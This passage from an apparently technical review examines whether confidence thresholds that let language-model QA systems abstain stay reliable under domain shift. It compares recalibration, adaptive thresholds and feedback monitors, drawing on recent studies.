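In the worst case, the shift replaces questions that the system always gets right with questions that it always gets wrong, and the share of questions replaced equals the distance. The added risk therefore can't be larger than the distance.

In the example with easy and hard questions, the share of hard questions among those answered rises from 20% to 70%, so the distance is 0.5. The bound is 9.2% + 50% = 59.2%, while the actual risk is 22.2%. The risk rises by only 13 percentage points because the error rates of the two groups differ by 26 points, while the bound allows for a difference of 100 points.

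A loose bound might still be useful if the deployer could calculate it, but she rarely knows the distance. The example calculated the distance from invented shares, whereas in practice she has two sets of questions, and hardly any question appears word for word in both. If the new questions come from a subject missing at calibration, the distance is 1 and the bound allows every answer to be wrong.

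Comparing the confidence scores in the two sets of answers is easier, but it only gives a minimum for the distance between them, because two sets can have identical scores and very different accuracy. To measure the full distance, the deployer would have to record whether each new answer was right. She could then count the errors directly and wouldn't need the bound.

### When the mix of questions changes

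Kamath and colleagues (2020) studied selective question answering under domain shift before the current generation of language models. According to Terven and colleagues, the 2020 study showed that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable in a new domain. Kamath and colleagues also trained a separate component to predict the model's errors, and it performed better when its training included examples from outside the original domain.

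More recently, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, isolated the effect of a changed mix. They used three small open models and ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions with four options each. The target was a selective risk of 10%, with 95% confidence. The calibration questions were one-third easy, one-third medium and one-third hard, while in the test set half were hard and only 17% easy. Over 500 random resamples, they counted how often the error rate on the test questions exceeded the target:

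| Model | Over target, same mix | Over target, more hard questions | Average selective risk, more hard questions | Over target, more hard questions, one threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 5.1% | 11% |

Many of the misses behind the 47% were probably narrow, because Qwen's average risk was still just under the target. Even when the mix stayed the same, the threshold missed 11% of the time, more than the permitted 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. However, their procedure tests 100 thresholds and picks the most lenient one that passes, without correcting for the number of tests. The test sets were also small enough for chance alone to push some error rates over 10%. The change in mix accounts for the rise from 11% to 47%.

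Salem and colleagues had sorted the questions by the model's own confidence, so adding hard questions meant adding low-confidence ones, and this design alone could have made a confidence threshold fail. They repeated the test using a different model's scores to define difficulty. In that test, the single threshold went over target in 31% of resamples for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma.

Giving each group of questions its own threshold works because the error rate in a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' error rates. If the error rate is at most 10% among answers to easy questions and at most 10% among answers to hard ones, it is at most 10% in any mixture of the two. But every group needs enough labelled questions. To support a 10% target at 95% confidence, a group needs 29 answers without an error. If five groups split the 5% failure probability so that all five thresholds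 hold at once, each group needs 44.

Salem and colleagues' full method arranges the groups in a tree. In the laptop company, the root would contain all questions, with departments below it and difficulty levels below those. The system first compares a question's score with the threshold for its narrowest group. If the score doesn't pass, or the group had too little data to certify a threshold, the system tries the next group up. It abstains if the score doesn't pass at the root either. Each broader threshold is calibrated only on questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, because it will be applied only to such questions.

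When the mix stayed the same, this method kept Qwen and Llama within the target in all 500 resamples, and Gemma in 97% of them. But Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 48%, Llama's from 70% to 48%, and Gemma's from 29% to 8%. Sharing the failure probability among the groups caused about 11 points of Qwen's 37-point drop, and the tree itself caused the rest.

The protection also covers only groups that someone has defined and that the system can recognise when a question arrives. A threshold for each existing department doesn't help with a department that joins next year.

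### When the questions come from another dataset

Salem and colleagues also applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another. They first tested thresholds from MMLU-Pro, which has harder academic questions with up to ten options, on ARC-Challenge. With these thresholds, Qwen and Gemma answered none of the ARC questions, and Llama answered 29%, compared with 70% when its threshold was calibrated on ARC.

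A shift to a new domain can reduce coverage as well as accuracy, so the tester has to report both. If the system answered nothing, it would make no errors, and a tester who looked only at the error rate would record no failure, even though the employees would notice the missing answers.

These results are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem. Salem and colleagues attribute the two zeros to a larger shift in those models' scores, but they also report that models of this size could answer almost nothing on MMLU-Pro itself with a 10% target, so there may have been no useful threshold to transfer. In a second test, from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the models answered nothing even when the researchers calibrated on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, so the old threshold can't be the only cause. Kotte's cross-dataset tests, in which most thresholds missed their target, are better evidence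 of excess errors.

Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated a selector for Qwen3-14B's answers on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to 500 questions from Natural Questions. Coverage fell from 31% to 9.5%, and selective risk, the share of released answers that were wrong, rose from 14.5% to 43%. At the stricter threshold of 0.85, no more than 15% of released answers should have been wrong if the scores were still calibrated, but 34% were. The simpler filter, recalibrated P(True), had a selective risk of 64%.

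By the researchers' own score, the selector did worse on Natural Questions than a system that refuses everything, which would score zero. But when they reviewed 75 of the Natural Questions responses, they found that the exact-match grader had marked 19 correct answers as errors. Correcting these raised the selector's score from −0.012 to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero. The selector may therefore be no worse than constant refusal, but there is no evidence that it is better.

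Its ranking of answers held up much better. AUROC was 0.852 on TriviaQA and 0.787 on Natural Questions, which is higher than the original P(True) signal's AUROC on TriviaQA. A signal can rank answers this well and still release so many wrong ones partly because AUROC doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right.

A threshold might release half of a model's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right in a familiar domain, the system releases 300 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a selective risk (the share of released answers that are wrong) of 6.25%. If the model gets only 200 of 1,000 right in a harder domain, the system releases 100 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and the selective risk more than quadruples to 28.6%. AUROC is identical in both domains if right answers have the same distribution of scores in each, and so do wrong answers.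 A tester who reported only AUROC would then miss the increase in selective risk.

Natural Questions was harder for Qwen. When Terven and colleagues only stated the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, 74% of its answers on Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 43% on TriviaQA.

In a sufficiently difficult domain, a model that can abstain has almost no correct outputs left to release. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to pick out the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested them on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and general tweets. The task differs from question answering, but the decision to release or withhold an output is the same.

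On filings, the smallest generative model, with half a billion parameters, made at least one mistake in 34.3% of sentences. In the 40% of sentences where it was most confident, the rate was below 2%. On news, the base risk was 58.8%, and withholding most sentences lowered the risk to roughly 15–25%. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained a mistake, and no signal could isolate a reasonably large group without mistakes. With a base risk that high, even a perfect signal would have to withhold 94% of the sentences to reach a target of 10%, according to the formula for the minimum abstention rate.

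A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters still made mistakes in 86% of the tweets. The exact numbers won't apply to a current system, because these were very small models trained on about 1,000 sentences and general tweets differ greatly from company filings. The results for filings and news are also somewhat better than a deployer would get, because Zheng and colleagues ranked the sentences within each test set and kept a chosen share. A deployer who fixes a threshold on filings can't choose what share of the news sentences will pass it.

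A threshold can fail when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B on ARC with their default prompt, which gave a selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) of 7.3% and a coverage of 87%. A more formal wording hardly changed either figure. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled selective risk to 20.3%, twice the target, and cut coverage to 67%, which might have looked like caution.

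### Whether the signal still ranks answers

The deployer can find a new threshold if only the proportion of right answers has changed, but no threshold will help if the signal no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Probes may be prone to this second problem because researchers train them on a particular set of questions.

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes. Their test framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test questions fixed and makes the training data less similar to them in five steps. Each probe is trained on the same dataset as the test; on many datasets, excluding the tested one; on one other dataset from the same task; on several datasets from a different task; or on one dataset from a different task. The tasks are question answering and summarisation, and every probe gets 1,800 training examples.

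They measured ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio. To calculate it, an evaluator removes answers in order of increasing confidence, tracks the average quality of those that remain, and compares the improvement with what a perfect ordering would achieve. A perfect signal scores 1, a random one 0, and one that is worse than random scores below 0. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets with short answers:

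| Training data for the probe | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer | Token probability (no training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many datasets, tested one left out | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

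In the last column, token probability scores 0.57 in every row because it requires no training, so changing the training data can't affect it. This makes it a fair baseline for the probes. Outside their own domain, only one of the trained methods beat it on short answers, scoring 0.59 when the training data covered many datasets. The constant score doesn't show that token probability is robust to new questions, because every row used the same questions.

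Token probability can become a much less reliable signal when the test material changes. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the probability of the whole output had an AUROC of 0.839 on filings, 0.661 on news and 0.626 on tweets. The model wrote its output in JSON, and the probabilities of the brackets and labels that format requires stayed close to 1 whatever the text was about. This is probably why the whole-output probability averaged above 0.9 even for wrong outputs on tweets. Counting only the tokens that spelled out the names gave a lower AUROC on filings (0.801) but a higher one on news (0.690) and tweets (0.721). A deployer who chose between the two signals by their AUROC on filings would therefore have chosen the worse one for news and tweets.

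Stacey and colleagues found the same pattern in the design of probes. Two of the probes in the table differ only in the layer they read. The gap between them was 0.09 on familiar data, but 0.49 when the training data came from several datasets of a different task. In a smaller comparison across two models, a probe that averaged the hidden states over all the answer's tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data, and one that used only the last token scored 0.57. When the training data came from a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09, a difference that tests on familiar data alone would not have shown.

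The middle-layer probe's results don't strictly follow the order of the five grades. It did better after training on several datasets from a different task (0.35) than on one dataset from the same task (0.26), so variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the grades also differ in the length and difficulty of the answers.

The results depend on the grader as well. The scores in the table use an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the middle-layer probe kept 66–81% of its familiar-data score in three of the four shifted settings, but only 46% in the fourth, where it was trained on one dataset from the same task. With longer answers and the original grader, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Token probability was no better than chance on the longer answers,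 even without a shift.

Plots of the hidden states suggest why a probe trained on one dataset can fail on another. Within each dataset, right and wrong answers partly separate, and a probe trained on that dataset can find the boundary, but the boundary is in a different place in another dataset. The model's hidden states still contain information about correctness, but in a different direction from the one the probe learned.

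One remedy, tested by Stacey and colleagues, is to combine the middle-layer probe with token probability and give token probability more weight the further a question lies from the training data. For Llama's short answers, this scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 with the tested dataset left out, and 0.57 in the other three settings, where it used only token probability. It offered no protection for long answers. The method also ranks all the test questions together, so it would need to be modified for a live system that receives one question at a time.

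Recalibration can go wrong for a similar reason. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents a way to calibrate confidence without knowing the right answers. The method samples two answers to each calibration question, records whether they agree, and fits a curve that converts a confidence score, such as token probability, into an expected rate of agreement. In use, the system generates only one answer and uses the curve to convert that answer's score into a confidence estimate.

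Across nine reasoning models and five tasks, this cut the average calibration error of token probability from 0.197 to 0.069 when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. No other method without labels did as well in their comparison. In mathematics, the error fell from 0.102 to 0.045. But when they fitted the curve on one mathematics dataset and used it on another, the error was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for unadjusted token probability. The relationship between score and agreement in the first dataset didn't hold in the second.

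Other shifts did less damage. When the mathematics questions changed language, the recalibrated scores had an error of 0.081, compared with 0.135 for the raw scores. They also beat the raw scores when a curve fitted on one question-answering dataset was applied to another, but with an error of 0.180 they were still poorly calibrated. A second version, which first learns a new confidence score from the model's hidden states, was slightly worse than the first on familiar data but better under all three kinds of shift, with an average error of 0.110 against 0.134. Zollo and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't apply after a shift. Even when there is no shift, it covers only whether the model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are right.

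### Signals that transfer better

Some probes do transfer well. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built one in *TriLens* that tracks how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. It takes three intermediate results from each layer, converts each into probabilities for the next token, and records only how spread out those probabilities are. For the three models they tested, this gives 84 to 126 numbers per answer, about a thirtieth of what a typical probe on hidden states uses.

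The TriLens probe averaged an AUROC of 0.907 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When it was trained on one of four question-answering datasets and tested on another, it averaged 0.848, and none of the 12 combinations fell below 0.79. An ordinary hidden-state probe averaged 0.678 on new datasets and 0.778 on the dataset it was trained on, which is still below TriLens's average on new datasets. Training TriLens on all four datasets at once lowered its AUROC by only about 0.014 compared with training a separate probe for each.

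This is strong evidence that probes can work outside their training data, but it doesn't show that a threshold set in one domain would still work in another. Yang and colleagues didn't test a threshold, and they balanced every dataset so that half the answers were right. In the worked example, selective risk rose because the share of right answers fell from 60% to 20%, and a balanced test rules out that change. In two of the datasets, the labels came with the data, so they don't record whether the model would have answered correctly by itself. The questions in all four datasets are in English. Yang and colleagues treat the transfer result as a diagnostic, not as proof that the probe will work everywhere.

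In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) help explain why some probes transfer better than others. They compared 19 kinds of probe input across seven datasets, grouped into short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On the datasets they were trained on, simple probes using raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for reasonable results. On another dataset, and especially on another type of question, performance dropped and much of that advantage disappeared. Performance dropped less with more compact inputs, such as one that combines the spread of the model's hidden states across layers with the uncertainty of its output, and another that uses only the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. Larger probes generally transferred worse than simple linear ones, perhaps because they had learned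 more peculiarities of their training set.

The two large probe studies differ on which inputs work best. Stacey and colleagues found that token probabilities were a poor probe input under a large shift, and got their best results from the hidden states of a middle layer. Srey and colleagues took hidden states from the last layer, an average over layers, or all layers together, but didn't test a middle layer by itself. Hidden states may therefore transfer better than their comparison suggests, and neither study settles which input a deployer should choose.

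Srey and colleagues also tested a much larger change of domain. They trained probes on the seven datasets and used them to check individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. Without any labels from the new material, the best probes were broadly competitive with methods that needed no training, including ones that sampled five answers. With Qwen-3-8B, they were among the strongest methods on average. With Gemma and Llama, methods without training were often as good or better, and in some subjects the probes performed close to chance. A deployer with no labels could start with such a probe, but she couldn't tell from its average performance whether it would do poorly on her subject.

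### Run the test with the threshold frozen

The experiments suggest a fairly simple test for the laptop system. The deployer collects questions from a department whose questions were not used in the calibration, has someone label the right answers from current documents, and runs the system with the same model, prompt and threshold that it will have in use. She also records the answers that the threshold would have blocked.

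She should record coverage, selective risk, base risk and AUROC. If selective risk has risen but AUROC is about the same, the signal may still be useful with a new threshold. If AUROC is close to 0.5, she needs a different signal. If coverage has fallen sharply, the old threshold may be too strict, or the new questions may be too hard for the model, and the base risk will help her tell which. With a base risk of 95%, as on Zheng and colleagues' tweets, the model needs to improve before the threshold matters.

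How much the test can show depends on the number of answers the system releases, so low coverage means labelling more questions. If the system answers only one new question in ten, the company would need to label about 220 questions to get the 22 error-free answers its target requires, and more if the system makes any mistakes. A clear failure can take fewer labels to detect. If the true error rate were 10%, ten or more errors in 50 answers would occur only about 2.5% of the time.

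Testing on one new domain isn't enough. The trained method that narrowly beat token probability in Stacey and colleagues' comparison scored 0.59 when its training data covered many datasets, and −0.14 when it had trained on a single dataset from the same task. A developer who ran only the first test would have called it robust. Of the papers Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tested only one type of shift, and no two used the same combination of datasets. The laptop company could test the threshold on one department whose questions resemble the calibration set and on another whose questions don't, and report the two results separately. A pooled error rate would depend on how many questions the tester happened to collect from each department.

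The comparison also has to include the old threshold. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) calibrated a mathematics system on problems from a new domain and cut wrong submissions from 30.3% of all problems, with no threshold, to 5.8%. This shows that abstention can work in the new domain after fresh calibration, but to find out whether she can keep her existing threshold, a deployer has to test it on the new questions.

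## Recalibrate after a shift

If the old threshold fails in a new domain, the deployer can try to recalibrate it with whatever she has from that domain, which may be questions without answers, a small labelled set, or continuing feedback on the system's answers. Recalibration doesn't improve the model itself. By the formula for minimum abstention, a system with a base risk of 80% and a target of 10% must still withhold at least about 78% of questions. A new threshold also won't help if the confidence signal no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, as happened to many probes in the ProbeDrift tests.

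### Reweight the old questions

Unlabelled questions are the easiest data to collect. The deployer can use them to measure how common each kind of question has become, then weight the old calibration questions to match. Each kind's weight is its share of the new questions divided by its share of the calibration set.

In the earlier example, easy questions fell from 80% to 30% of the questions answered, and hard ones rose from 20% to 70%. Each easy question therefore gets a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and each hard one gets 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. With error rates of 4% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, the weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.375 × 4% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 30% = 22.2%. This is the actual selective risk after the shift, and calculating it doesn't require labelling any new questions.

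Tibshirani and colleagues applied this method to conformal prediction in 2019. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give its two conditions. The relationship between questions and right answers must stay the same, and the deployer must know the weights or estimate them very accurately. The first condition fails if the return period changes from 14 days to 30, because reweighting still treats the old answers as correct.

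The second condition is hard to meet when the two domains barely overlap. A common measure of a weighted sample's effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 100 answers in the easy-and-hard example are equivalent to about 39 unweighted ones. If only one of the 100 is about parental leave, but leave makes up half of the new questions, that answer gets a weight of 50 and the whole set is equivalent to about four unweighted answers. If the set contains no questions about leave, there are no leave answers to reweight.

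Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, also require a minimum coverage, so that a system can't meet its error target by answering almost nothing. Their procedure divides questions into groups fixed in advance and estimates a weight for each group. It then tests the weighted error rate of each candidate threshold, with an extra margin for mistakes in the weights. It can test coverage using unlabelled questions from the new domain, because the system's decision to answer doesn't depend on whether its answer is right. If no threshold passes both tests, the procedure refuses to certify one.

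Certifying a threshold is much harder when the weights must be estimated. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version given the exact weights certified a threshold in 583, while the version that estimated them did so in eight. Neither version certified a threshold that missed the error target or the coverage minimum. In one setting, certifying every time required a sample of 16,384 with exact weights and 1,048,576 with estimated weights, although other differences between the two versions contributed to the gap. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction, which guarantees neither selective risk nor coverage, issued thresholds in 40 settings and failed in all 40.

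Liu and colleagues also prove that the deployer has to assume more about the shift than a limit on its size. She might know only that no question has become more than twice as common. Then, at some targets and for any sample size, there are cases where a suitable threshold exists but every valid procedure refuses at least half the time. Grouping the questions avoids this if the weights are constant within each group. In a simulation designed to break this assumption, the procedure certified thresholds that missed the requirements, and nothing in its data revealed the problem.

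On real questions, they calibrated on SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages, and moved to NewsQA, which uses news articles. They required answers to at least 60% of questions with a selective risk of at most 10%. The procedure issued no threshold in any of the 2,000 runs, 1,000 with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This may partly reflect how strict the procedure is, since it certified fewer than 1% of the simulated settings, but labels examined afterwards suggest that the result was correct. At a selective risk of 10%, Llama could answer only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek 21%. A simpler method without the safety margins issued a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the resulting answers were wrong.

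### Label a new calibration set

The most direct repair is to repeat the scan from strict to lenient on labelled questions from the new domain. If these questions are exchangeable with future ones, the guarantee holds again. This works even when the right answers have changed, because the new labels come from current documents.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set aside 160 labelled items in each new domain for recalibration. Their models choose from a fixed list of options, for example to identify what a customer wants. If a system answers 64 of the 160 questions (40%), a 10% error target at 90% confidence allows at most two wrong answers. A 5% target requires at least 45 answers, even if none are wrong.

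In a hard domain, 160 labels may be far too few. The smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-0.6B, was right on only 19% of Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests with 77 options. Even with a perfect signal, it could release at most 34 of 160 answers at a 10% error target, and a single error among them would fail the test. In practice, 30–60% of its most confident decisions were wrong, so more labels wouldn't have produced a usable threshold.

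Any change to the model also requires recalibration. After training the models further on new domains, Saeed and colleagues recertified the thresholds for the original tasks. The larger model, Qwen3-4B, then had a selective risk of 4.7% at 86% coverage. The smaller one had a risk of 11.6% at 65% coverage, slightly above its 10% risk target. These figures come from one training run per model.

A deployer who wants to avoid labelling might calibrate on a wider range of old data and hope that the threshold transfers. The same study tested this. One threshold came from four familiar tasks, and a pooled one also used two extra datasets, on science questions and emotions. Of the nine shifted settings in the tests, four came from new datasets. The other five altered the familiar tasks, for example by rewording the options or making some answers rarer. With three training runs, that gave 27 tests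 at a 10% target:

| Model | Calibration data | Tests over target | Average coverage | Average selective risk | Abstention with the correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Familiar | 4 of 27 | 35.4% | 5.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Pooled | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Familiar | 6 of 27 | 61.2% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Pooled | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 17.2% |

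Pooling helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one. Five of the larger model's six failures with familiar data came from a single training run, so even its improvement is uncertain. Certifying a threshold separately on each kind of data and using the stricter one reduced failures to three and two, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results.

At a 5% target, the threshold set on familiar data failed in none of the smaller model's tests and in one of the larger model's. However, average coverage, the share of questions answered, was only 0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one.

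For the smaller model, the confidence signal mattered more than the calibration data. With pooled data, the probability of the chosen option led to 15 failures. The learned score used in the table, which also accounts for the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones, led to five. A probability of 0.6 likely means something different with four options than with 77.

The last column of the table shows how often the models abstained when the researchers removed the correct option. The models should have abstained every time, but they answered 62–90% of the questions. The full SHIFT-JEV system includes a check for unfamiliar inputs, but that check uses only the question text, which doesn't change when an option is removed. The system abstained on about 40% of the questions with either model. With the larger model, the abstention rates in the three training runs were 72%,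 14% and 38%.

### Adjust the threshold after each answer

If the domain keeps changing, a new calibration set soon goes out of date. Gibbs and Candès designed adaptive conformal inference for data that arrive one at a time. It produces prediction sets, such as a range of values that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The method keeps track of αₜ, the error rate that the next set allows for, and updates it after each outcome:

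αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right value and 0 if it didn't. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set wider. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. If αₜ falls below zero, the set includes every possible value, so the next outcome can't be a miss and αₜ has to rise. A similar limit applies at the top. Because αₜ stays within these limits, periods with fewer misses must offset periods with too many. After T outcomes, the miss rate is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of the 10% target. With a step size γ of 0.005, this margin is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 points after 10,000. A company that receives 50 questions a day would need 200 days to reach 10,000.

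In a test on share prices, a fixed method failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to its target. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the adaptive method's guarantee applies only on average over the whole stream, so the method can do badly in one month if it does better in others.

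### An update that loosens after errors

Kotte applied this idea to abstention. In 16 transfers, a model's threshold was set on one dataset and used on another. The shifts were from news to social media, from news to Wikipedia, or from trivia to search-engine questions. Fixed and adaptive thresholds each missed the 10% target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and met it only when the model released almost no answers. The adaptive threshold's count was the same at all seven step sizes. Adaptation seemed to work much better under gradual drift, which Kotte simulated by calibrating on the first part of a dataset and testing on the rest. There, it reduced failures from 15 of 25 configurations to one.

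The adaptive results have a problem, however. In the original method, a lower αₜ means more caution, so αₜ falls after an error. A confidence threshold works the other way round, since a higher one means more caution, and it should therefore rise after an error. Kotte's update keeps the original sign:

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − effₜ)

The system releases an output if its score is at least the threshold λ. The term effₜ is the loss on a released output and 0 for an abstention. With a threshold of 0.85, a step of 0.01 and a 10% target, a wrong answer lowers the threshold to 0.841, while a right answer or an abstention raises it to 0.851. The rule therefore becomes less strict after errors and stricter otherwise. The explanation in the main text and the pseudocode in the appendix both move the threshold this way, so this isn't a misprint in one formula.

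With this sign, small deviations grow. Errors lower the threshold, which releases more outputs and usually causes more errors. If errors are rare, the threshold keeps rising until the system stops answering. The transfer results largely fit this pattern. In eight of the 16 runs, the adaptive system withheld 10% of outputs or less, even though the average loss on what it released was between 0.43 and 0.73. In five others, it withheld at least 75%. Larger steps also led to less abstention, which averaged 59% at the smallest step and 26% at the largest.

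The experiments' code may have used the correct sign, but the results give little reason to think so. The results are therefore poor evidence that adaptive thresholds fail after a change of domain. The improvement under gradual drift is equally doubtful, because a threshold that rises until the system answers almost nothing also produces few failures. The result for fixed thresholds is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the update.

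Even with the sign corrected, the rule would control wrong answers as a share of all questions, not selective risk, because an abstention counts as zero loss.

### Learn from answered questions only

Users can mark an answer right or wrong only if they see it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that controls selective risk using only feedback on the answers users see.

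The algorithm keeps 1,000 candidate thresholds and picks one at random for each question, favouring those that have done well. Suppose it releases an answer with a confidence of 0.84 and the user marks it wrong. Every threshold up to 0.84 would have released the same answer, so the algorithm can penalise them all. If it withholds the answer, it learns only that every threshold above 0.84 would also have withheld it. Because the choice is random, the algorithm sometimes tries a lower threshold and learns how accurate the less confident answers are.

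The guarantee again applies to the long run, and it is loose. With a target of 10% and 30,000 questions, half of them answered, the formula allows a selective risk of about 24%.

The measured results were much better than that. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions in streams of 60,000, again with a 10% target. With GPT-5.4, selective risk was 7.0% when one question in five came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four in five did. Across the mixes and models, it was about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA. The error rate on the harder questions was therefore roughly twice the target, even when the stream as a whole met it. The feedback came from a smaller model that agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample of responses, and an 8% disagreement rate is large relative to a 10% target.

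Feedback on released answers can also provide an alarm. Kotte describes a betting test in which a deployer could start a score at 1, then multiply it by 1.9 after each wrong answer and by 0.9 after each right one. If 10% of answers are wrong, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. As long as each released answer has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the score ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. The test is therefore anytime-valid, meaning that the deployer can check the score after every answer without weakening the guarantee. With 30% of answers wrong, the score would reach 10 after roughly 20 answers. Questions with withheld answers don't change the score, so the test doesn't need labels for them. After an alarm, the deployer still has to find a new threshold.

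### Label some withheld questions

Kotte also tested an anytime-valid monitor that receives a label for every question, including those the system declines to answer. For each candidate threshold, the monitor computes an upper bound on the average error across past questions whose scores pass that threshold. The system then uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. On the same 16 transfers, the monitor never missed the target.

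A monitor that released nothing would have had the same record. Kotte's coverage figures for the monitor, 65–97%, come from two easier settings (extracting JSON fields with a 10% target and naming entities in news with a 40% target), so they don't apply to the 16 transfers. Base risk in the transfers ranged from 40% to 84%, so even with a perfect signal, a system that met the 10% target could have answered at most 67% of the easiest set and 18% of the hardest. The monitor would have released less than that because continuous checking requires more data. Even for a single threshold, its formula requires more than 115 error-free answers to support a 10% target, while a one-off test requires 22.

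Kotte attributes the monitor's success to the extra labels and offers a proof that feedback on answered questions alone can't guarantee an error rate below the target at every moment under arbitrary shift. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first released answer and makes it wrong. The error rate is then 100%, so only a system that never answers can meet the guarantee.

That reasoning is correct, but it also applies to a system that gets labels for every question. Such a system still has to decide whether to answer before it learns whether the answer is right, so the same adversary defeats it. The monitor's guarantee covers the average error over all questions that pass a threshold, whether or not the system released the answers. An adversary could supply questions that the model gets right while the monitor withholds answers, and one that it gets wrong each time the monitor releases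 an answer. The average error would then stay low even though every released answer was wrong. With Lee and colleagues' algorithm, however, feedback on answered questions is enough for a long-run guarantee, even against an adversary who can see the algorithm's past choices but not its next one.

Most shifts don't depend on the system's decisions in this way, and labels on withheld questions are still very useful when they don't. If the deployer sees only the released answers, she can't tell whether a lower threshold would be safe without trying it on users. With labels for a random sample of withheld questions, she can count the errors that the lower threshold would have released and keep the current threshold if there are too many.

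At the laptop company, those labels may take fairly little work. Staff already answer the questions that the system declines, so someone only has to compare their replies with the answers the model would have given. The answers that the system releases need a separate check, because an employee who reads "30 days", stated without any doubt, has little reason to report it as wrong.

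## Test with part of the evidence missing

Suppose the laptop company has recalibrated its system, and a week later someone deletes the warranty page. Employees ask the same questions as before, and the retriever still puts five passages in the prompt because it returns the closest matches, however poor. The system will abstain only if its confidence falls when the passages don't contain the answer. A calibration set collected while the page existed hardly tests this.

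The remaining text can fall short in several ways. It may have nothing to do with laptops. It may cover laptop returns but give no deadline, like a page on how to pack a laptop for return. It may contain only part of a chain of facts, as when one page states that the supplier's terms apply but the page with those terms is missing. Or it may be too general, such as a statement that electronics have return periods of 14 to 60 days.

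Irrelevant text is the easiest to recognise. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), refusals reached 95% when random passages replaced the ones that supported the answer. Related text is harder because it resembles the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about the laboratory whose room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage on what causes 404 errors is closely related but doesn't mention a laboratory.

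A model's confidence can rise well before it has all the facts it needs to answer. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) gave a model the facts in three-step chains one at a time. With two of the three facts, the model's average confidence was 0.71, but it succeeded only 6% of the time. Its confidence rose with every added paragraph, while its success rate stayed near zero until it had the last fact. With the same two facts, a separately trained confidence estimator gave 0.16. This estimator was trained on both incomplete and complete evidence, and a version trained only on complete evidence did worse on every measure.

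### Label the evidence as sufficient or insufficient

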